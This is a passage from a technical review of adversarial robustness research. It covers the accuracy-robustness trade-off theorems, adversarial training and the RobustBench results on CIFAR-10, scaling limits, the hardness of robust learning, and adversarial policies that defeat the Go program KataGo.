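The boxes may be too small, because the researchers had only 300 original photographs of each seed class and made the rest by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering those. But the 0.80 would have to be about 0.0003 for the theorem to cover a typical change of 1%, and sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

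Tighter packing did not make the networks more robust. Malekzadeh Goradel's group attacked four network designs, each undefended and with three different defences, at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. As resolution rose over that range, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of pictures fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated pictures. The group leaves open whether the data's geometry or the networks caused this.

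An averaging argument from Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the networks are the source of the vulnerability. A classifier can shrink a large picture by averaging neighbouring pixels and then apply a robust low-resolution network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared size of an attacker's change, so extra resolution needn't lower the best achievable robustness, although the lost detail may reduce ordinary accuracy.

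Defenders of the impossibility results can still claim that their theorems hold for any data that is spread out enough, and that imperfect classifiers and ambiguous labels limit robust accuracy. But they haven't proved that small changes must defeat every classifier of photographs. Their opponents can't yet prove the opposite, because they would have to show that real classes are well separated, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to test. The opponents' best evidence that a robust classifier is possible is human vision, which Pal and colleagues cite as very good, though imperfect, at resisting small changes to natural images. Even if such a classifier exists, training one may take an impractical amount of computation.

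## A constructed task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

The limits in the theorems about spheres and cubes come from the shape of the input space. Tsipras and colleagues found a limit that comes from the information a classifier relies on. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, robust accuracy rose from 0% to about 42%, but standard accuracy fell from 92.2% to 79.6%. To find out whether such a drop in standard accuracy can be unavoidable, they built an artificial task in which no classifier can have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy.

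### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example in the task has a label, +1 or −1, chosen by a fair coin flip, and a list of numbers called features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. Each of the remaining d features comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at η (eta), a small positive number, if the label is +1 and at −η if it is −1.

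Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of any one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average is centred 0.03 from zero with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature can be at most 95% accurate, so a more accurate one has to use the weak features.

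Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, twice η. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves the centre of its bell curve from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of an example labelled −1, and their average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature therefore has a robust accuracy of 95%, the same as its standard accuracy.

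### Why 99% accuracy leaves at most 19% robustness

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict holds for any classifier, including one that combines the features in some cleverer way. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

p · δ / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the first feature. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

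The proof concerns inputs where the first feature indicates one label and the weak features come from the bell curves for the other. These inputs make up 5% of ordinary data, where the weak features are right, and 95% of data under the attack, where the first feature is right. The input doesn't contain anything that distinguishes the two cases, so the classifier has to treat them the same way.

Let s be the share of these conflicts in which the classifier follows the first feature. Doing so lowers its standard accuracy by 0.05s and raises its robust accuracy by 0.95s, 19 times as much. If its standard accuracy is 99%, 0.05s can't exceed 0.01, so s is at most 20% and robust accuracy rises by at most 19 percentage points. When the features agree, the classifier can gain robust accuracy only by contradicting all of them, which lowers standard accuracy 19 times as much as it raises robust accuracy.

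More data can't help, because the proof holds however the classifier learned, even if it knows the probabilities exactly. On the two concentric spheres, a classifier with no errors could also be robust. In this task, the most accurate classifier relies heavily on the weak features, and extra data only helps a network learn them better.

The training method determines where a classifier falls on the trade-off. For a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues analysed a standard kind of linear classifier trained with unlimited data. Ordinary training gives it more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it 95% on both.

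Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s showed a similar pattern. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a certain strength. This makes the artificial task a plausible model of real data, but the theorem covers only the artificial task.

### The reply from separated classes

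Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images are different because their classes don't overlap. In four image collections, they measured the distance between each training image and the nearest training image with a different label, using the largest difference in any single pixel value as the distance.

| Collection | Usual budget | Closest pair with different labels | Ratio |
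|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures.

They then proved that if classes are separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose any two members of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class. If an attacker moves a picture by less than r, it is still less than r from the original picture, which belongs to the correct class, and more than r from every other class. The classifier therefore gives the right answer. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked picture is at most 0.031 from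 its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

The classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' task. The first feature sometimes doesn't match the class, and the other features follow bell curves, which extend indefinitely, so the same list of numbers can belong to either class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't intrinsic to image classification.

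The proof is sound, but the measurements give it less support than they seem to. Two pictures count as 0.212 apart if just one colour value differs by that much, and in high dimensions almost any two examples differ that much somewhere. Examples from the artificial task would also be well separated by this measure. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, some 70 times the 0.06 by which the attacker can change each feature. Yet the theorem shows that no classifier for this task is both very accurate and robust. A separated sample therefore doesn't show that the classes themselves are separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pictures at hand, and that drawing conclusions about all pictures requires assuming that these are representative.

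The proof also doesn't show how to train such a classifier, which would have to measure an image's distance from every possible picture of a cat. When Yang and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network withstood their attack on about 93% of the training pictures but only 43.5% of new ones. They see this as a failure to generalise and blame current training methods. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the best robust accuracy in their CIFAR-10 experiments from 48.6% to 52.3%.

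A robust classifier can be hard to learn even when one exists. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied classes that a straight boundary can separate with a margin just large enough for the budget. For any learning method, there is some task of this kind where the number of examples needed to reach a given robust error is proportional to the dimension, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy is not. If the classes are further apart than the budget requires, a suitable method avoids this dependence on dimension.

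### Features that people don't see

Human vision resists small changes, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile patterns people ignore. If so, part of a model's accuracy may depend on the patterns an attacker exploits.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looked for such patterns in real images. It calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains correlated under every permitted change to the image. A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label, as with the weak features in the artificial task.

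In one experiment, they made training pictures that looked mislabelled. They took a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, and changed it by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, such as "frog". They then labelled it "frog", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on such pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

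When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every class the label of the next class. A network that learned from visible shapes would then have called real dogs "frogs" and scored close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so the small changes must have carried real information about the new classes. They note that robust features leaking into the changes could explain a little of the accuracy in the random version. Such leakage can't explain the result in the harder version, because the visible features there pointed to the wrong class.

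They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they started with an unrelated picture and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. The new picture mostly contained features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on the new pictures gave 85.4% standard accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original data gave 95.3% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to make the new pictures, robust accuracy was again 0%. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data.

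This account also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Szegedy's group found in 2013. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs, and the ones that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also more vulnerable to attacks made for the original network.

But fragile features don't always force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on fragile features, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. They also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in general, and proposes checking whether they help under several kinds of training.

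Gorton and Lewis offer another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). They argue that attacks exploit interference between features, which arises in superposition, when a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep separate. The two accounts are compatible, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training drops non-robust features, leaving the network with fewer features to pack together. On synthetic data where the robust and non-robust features were known, training dropped exactly the non-robust ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) says the field recognises several contributing causes and no single explanation for every case.

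### When a small change should alter the answer

A classifier should change its answer when a permitted change turns the picture into something else. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A classifier that still answers "3" is wrong, even though it is robust by the usual definition.

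The researchers altered digits without reference to any particular classifier. A program looked for similar digits from another class, lined them up with the original and copied over some of the differences. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. They showed digits to 40 people and counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of those who saw it gave it the same new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of digits and hand editing succeeded on 88%.

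One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of this size. It agreed with people on only 63% of the digits altered by the program and 12% of those edited by hand. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it assumed that no permitted change alters which digit the image shows.

More robust classifiers did worse on these pictures. Of the pictures the program successfully altered at a budget of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51%, while one defended model agreed on only 8%. Networks trained to resist changes smaller than 0.1 were also more prone to this mistake than undefended ones. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but at large budgets the robust networks still did worse than an undefended one.

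These results also weaken the argument from separation. On MNIST, the closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so a nearest-class classifier built on those digits would keep its answer under any change of 0.3. But with changes of that size, Tramèr and colleagues' program led people to label 21 of 100 digits differently. MNIST looks well separated partly because it leaves out many shapes that people would recognise as digits.

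Choosing a smaller budget avoids some of these errors, but no single budget suits every change. In one photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and showed that random noise of the same Euclidean size was imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise. They also prove that classifying pictures is as hard as finding a distance measure that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. With such a measure, a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known example.

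### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, while the best ordinary model has a standard accuracy of 99.5%. Some of this gap reflects different network designs. But robust CIFAR-10 models that could be compared with an ordinary model of the same design still had lower standard accuracy, by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024.

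That model's scores are both far above the 79.6% and 42% that Tsipras and colleagues reported at the same budget, so much of the loss in accuracy they measured was avoidable. Whether the rest is avoidable remains open. Larger models and more training data account for part of the progress, and better training methods may reduce the loss further. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that using much smaller changes in adversarial training on pictures near the boundary between classes improved standard accuracy and hardly affected robustness. They treat the trade-off as a product of the training method and report a better balance than 14 competing methods.

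Recent theoretical results differ on whether accuracy and robustness must conflict. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves another case in which robust training lowers accuracy even with unlimited data. It studies simplified transformers that use examples in their input to learn to separate classes whose data follow bell curves. Except in one special case, adversarial training against perturbations of any size above zero leaves them less accurate than the best standard classifier.

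Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, obtain a more favourable result for two classes whose probabilities vary smoothly. They compare the most robust of all possible classifiers with the most accurate. The boundaries of these two classifiers differ by at most a constant times the budget ε if the boundary between the classes is smooth, and by at most a constant times √ε if it has corners.

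Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier results about simple classifiers. They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are consistent because the artificial task doesn't meet the new theorem's assumptions. The task's first feature takes only two values, so its probabilities don't vary smoothly. The new bound also measures how far the boundary moves, and when inputs have many dimensions, even a small move can change the labels of many of them.

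The guarantee for classifiers trained on a finite sample requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. With 784 pixels and a budget of 0.1, that number exceeds 10^1,000, so the guarantee covers no network trained on a real collection of images.

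## The CIFAR-10 benchmark: what robustness costs in data, model size and computing

No theorem so far rules out a network that labels photographs both accurately and robustly, but researchers have tried for more than a decade without building one. In the best-studied test, CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change each of a picture's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy at this budget rose from 44% for a 2017 network to 74% for a 2024 network that used far more data and computation, and it has since stalled.

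### Training on attacked pictures

Most of the progress comes from adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as two nested searches. The inner search looks for the permitted change to a training picture that raises the network's loss most, and the outer one adjusts the network to lower the loss on the changed pictures. On CIFAR-10 each round went as follows:

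1. Move the training picture to a random point within the budget.
2. Work out, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 from the original.
4. After seven repetitions of steps 2 and 3, update the network using the altered picture and its correct label.

The inner search can miss the worst change because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures and found peaks of almost equal height. They conjectured that an attacker using the same kind of search will rarely do much better, though they couldn't rule out a few isolated higher peaks.

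When attacks could change pictures by large amounts, networks trained on a weak, one-step attack had no resistance to attacks with several steps. Small networks that ordinary training could make accurate gave every picture the same label when trained against the strong attack. Robustness takes a larger network because the boundaries between labels must stay away from a whole box of altered pictures around each original, which makes them more complicated.

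"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

### Why many early defences failed stronger tests

Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change the input to raise the loss. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any errors, for instance by making the network's output jump as the input changes. The attack then fails to find the errors, and the network looks robust until someone searches for them another way.

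RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, therefore tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One of these is a random search that needs no gradient. If another attack lowers a defence's score further, RobustBench records the lower score. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 1.5%, including one at 0.00%. Another, *k-Winners-Take-All*, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the output change abruptly. It scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, and 7.4% when testers repeated the random search 30 times. An attack designed for this defence reduced a related network's score to 0.16%.

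AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence built on an existing robust network scored 71.3%, but fell to 64.2% when testers also used image changes computed on the original network.

### From 44% to 74%

The table gives the best RobustBench entry for selected years, using the lowest robust accuracy that any recorded attack produced.

| Year | Extra training pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
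|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | More photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | More photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The first row shows the retested result for the network of Mądry and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the best entry trained on those alone reaches 58.1%. Much of the later gain therefore depends on extra data, most recently from image generators.

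Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network in the last row, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Another team soon appeared to beat it by adding a step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The modified network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, the figure Bunzel uses for the most robust model. But attacks adapted to MeanSparse cut this to 73.1%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first. Two years without a new record could reflect the cost of training or a loss of interest in the benchmark, as well as the difficulty of the problem.

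### A fitted ceiling near 90%

To find out how far larger networks and more data could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. Better pictures lower both B and E. Even with perfect synthetic pictures, the fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of only about 90%.

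According to the formula, the previous record-holding model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters then beat that model, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point with the same amount of training computation.

Adversarial training takes more computing than ordinary training because each update requires attacking the model first. According to Bartoldson's group, an update with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Their best network took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that reaching human performance with the same methods would take about 10^30, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

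The ceiling is a forecast, although the paper's abstract calls perfect robustness "impossible". It extends a curve to roughly a billion times the computation used for the paper's best network, and it covers only one family of networks and one training method. The form of the curve's equation also assumes that some loss may remain at any scale.

They looked for an explanation in the 2,629 altered test pictures that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled each picture. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, about 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer showed the object in their label. In 39% of those, the network and most of the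 people agreed on a wrong object, and the rest showed no clear object.

A change of 8/255 (about 0.031) is therefore sometimes enough to make a picture show something else. This weakens the argument that CIFAR-10's classes are well separated. The closest training photographs with different labels differ by 0.212 in some colour value, but these altered pictures resembled another class after changes of at most 0.031.

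If people would also have recognised the 7,371 altered pictures that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the fitted ceiling. The match may be partly luck, since it rests on three researchers and an untested assumption. Invalid pictures explain only a small part of the network's failures, because it also fails on 1,902 pictures whose object remains recognisable. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated accuracy of people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

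Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a reason for the remaining gap. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. A set of pictures that varies in almost every direction is likely to include one close to any given picture.

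Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this number was lower, but even for the most robust networks the number was far higher than for real photographs. The correlation doesn't establish that the spread causes low robust accuracy. Each search also started from different noise, so some of the spread may come from the starting points.

### More examples

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why classifiers remain vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one is computationally infeasible even with enough data, or researchers have not yet found the right method. The theorems on concentration concern the first possibility. Three other results concern the resources needed to find a robust classifier when one exists.

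Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method or type of model. Their task has two classes whose features follow bell curves with different centres. One example can be enough for high standard accuracy. If the noise is about as large as it can be for one example to suffice, the number of examples needed to resist a fixed change to every feature grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of features.

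For example, suppose each of 10,000 features is centred at +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 4. A learner is trained on one example from the +1 class and uses that example's values as weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels in the sum. The total averages about 10,000 for the +1 class and −10,000 for the other, with a spread of only about 1,700, so mistakes are extremely rare.

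An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 will push each one against its weight. These changes add up, shifting the total by about 16,000, enough to reverse almost every answer. If the learner averages 16 examples, the noise in each weight is four times smaller. The same attack then shifts the total by only about 5,800, and the classifier withstands it.

The exact growth rate depends on the bell-curve assumption, but Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on popular image collections. Bubeck and colleagues proved an upper limit on the data needed for a broad set of tasks. If a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples by testing every candidate classifier against them. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the task of Schmidt and colleagues, a number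 proportional to d is enough.

Larger training datasets bring diminishing returns in practice. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* measured how often attacks succeed without using a model's internals, which is a different test from RobustBench's. Ten times more data reduced the success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%.

### More parameters

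A classical rule of thumb says that a model can fit n examples exactly once it has about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of values in each input. Smoothness matters because it limits how much a small change to the input can alter the output. The Lipschitz constant L measures it as the largest ratio of output change to input change. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the law, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, as

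L ≥ m · √(nd/p)

where p is the number of parameters. The labels contain random noise, and m is how far the model's training error falls below the noise level. A model can get below that level only by matching some of the noise.

The proof starts from the fact that, in a concentrated space, a fixed smooth function gives nearly the same output for most random inputs. Its chance of matching the noise on n examples is therefore tiny, roughly exp(−m²nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about m²nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

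CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, which networks usually receive as 150,528 values each, so its nd is about 190 billion.

These figures assume that the pictures vary freely in all their dimensions. If photographs effectively vary in only about 20 directions, as the measurements of Salvatore and colleagues suggest, the figure for ImageNet would be nearer 26 million parameters, an ordinary size for a network. The concentration assumption, which the theorems on spheres and cubes also make, does not fit real photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version for arbitrary data, but without the extra factor of d. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* relaxes the assumption less drastically, and also covers models with several outputs and non-independent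 data.

The law does not apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise in its labels. A large p also doesn't guarantee smoothness, because the law shows only that a smaller network cannot fit the noise smoothly.

### More computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also built a task where relatively little data is enough to identify a robust classifier, but a large class of learning methods would take exponentially long to find it.

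The two classes differ along a few hidden directions in a space with many dimensions. Along each hidden direction, examples of one class cluster around certain values, and examples of the other class cluster in the gaps between them. A classifier that knows the directions can tell the classes apart even after a moderate change to the examples. But the clusters in each class are arranged so that their overall average, spread and many higher statistics match those of a bell curve. A learning algorithm that searches along the wrong directions finds almost nothing unusual, and there are exponentially many directions to try.

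One more feature equals 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second. This feature makes ordinary classification trivial, but an attacker whose budget exceeds ρ can switch its value from one class's to the other's. A robust learner therefore has to find the hidden directions.

The theorem covers statistical query methods, which learn only from averages over the data. These include logistic regression and the gradient descent that trains neural networks. Any such method needs exponentially many averages, even if each is accurate to within an exponentially small error. The proof doesn't cover other methods, such as copying the label of the nearest known example, though Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those methods too.

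A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covers every efficient learning method but relies on an unproved assumption. The classifier must distinguish random bit strings from those produced by a particular generator using the product of two secret primes. The generated strings are so rare among all strings that a random one is almost always far from all of them, so a robust classifier exists. Anyone who knows the primes can run it quickly. The proof relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which holds that without the primes no efficient method can recognise which numbers are squares modulo their product.

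Neither result uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the time needed to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula grows exponentially in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that if the refutation holds, every lower bound resting on the hypothesis has a false premise. The theorem about statistical query methods is unaffected because its proof assumes nothing about which problems are hard.

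The refutation doesn't undermine the quadratic residuosity assumption either. That assumption rules out only methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the input's length. The new algorithm runs in less than exponential time but is still far slower than that, and Szeider calculates that it is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. An efficient way to factor large numbers would break the assumption, because it would reveal the primes.

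Both tasks are artificial, and Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether a similar result holds for natural data. The theorems limit what a method can learn from examples alone. A designer who knows the hidden directions or the primes can build them into the classifier, much as a designer who knows that only distance matters can solve the two-spheres task.

### What human vision shows

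Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, like Pal and colleagues, cite human vision as evidence that robust classifiers can exist. This evidence does not show how much data or computation an artificial system would need to match human vision.

People are not completely robust, however. Bartoldson and colleagues review experiments in which small changes to images shifted human judgements. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool ordinary networks also misled people, but only when they had little time to look. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues used networks trained to be robust to make changes to high-resolution photographs that were small in Euclidean distance but still misled people, and extra viewing time didn't always help. Other researchers found that neurons in the primate visual system are also susceptible to such changes.

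These experiments probably understate how easily altered pictures can fool people. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so the pictures are altered to fool a network instead. Networks also do better when the changes target a different network. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network directly with seven steps, it got 50.0% of pictures right. It got 64.2% right when the changes targeted an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they targeted an ordinarily trained version of the same network, close to its 87.3% on unaltered pictures.

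Even so, people correctly labelled most of the altered pictures that fooled the best network, so robustness well above the current record is possible on this benchmark. Making networks more like human vision may not be enough to achieve it. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between similarity to human vision and robustness under AutoAttack.

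## Go programs: a persistent weakness that no theorem requires

People misread some of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures too, so part of a network's failure on that benchmark may be unavoidable. The board game Go is a clearer case because its rules determine who has won and a flawless way to play exists. The best Go programs are stronger than any human, yet they lose to opponents that a beginner can beat.

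In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses this network to search through possible continuations, and each step of the search is called a "visit". Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that without search the strongest KataGo network of the time played like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits per move it played better than any human.

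### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they gave the adversary no access to its internal weights. Training worked as follows:

1. The adversary began with random weights and played against an early, weak version of KataGo.
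2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it won often enough, the researchers replaced its opponent with a stronger version. Later they let KataGo search more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in a row. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in force, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost every game.

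Repeating the training against the modified KataGo produced a different adversary, which also beat the unmodified program. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. In tests of 50 games each, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at 10 million, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

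The adversary is nonetheless a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server. It beats KataGo only by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer be saved. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

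The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed only in the colour of one or two stones. The change broke the ring but didn't affect the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

More search reduces KataGo's weakness but doesn't eliminate it. In ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, a Go expert on the team identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that this adversary won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

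The expert also learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

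Other strong Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. People have since used the ring attack to beat both, and also the closed-source program FineArt.

### Three attempts at repair

The weakness has persisted even though the trap is easy to explain to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

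KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence in December 2022. They set 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, to start from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This is a form of adversarial training, which has been the most effective defence for image classifiers. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues found that versions with more of this training still lost to new ring attacks.

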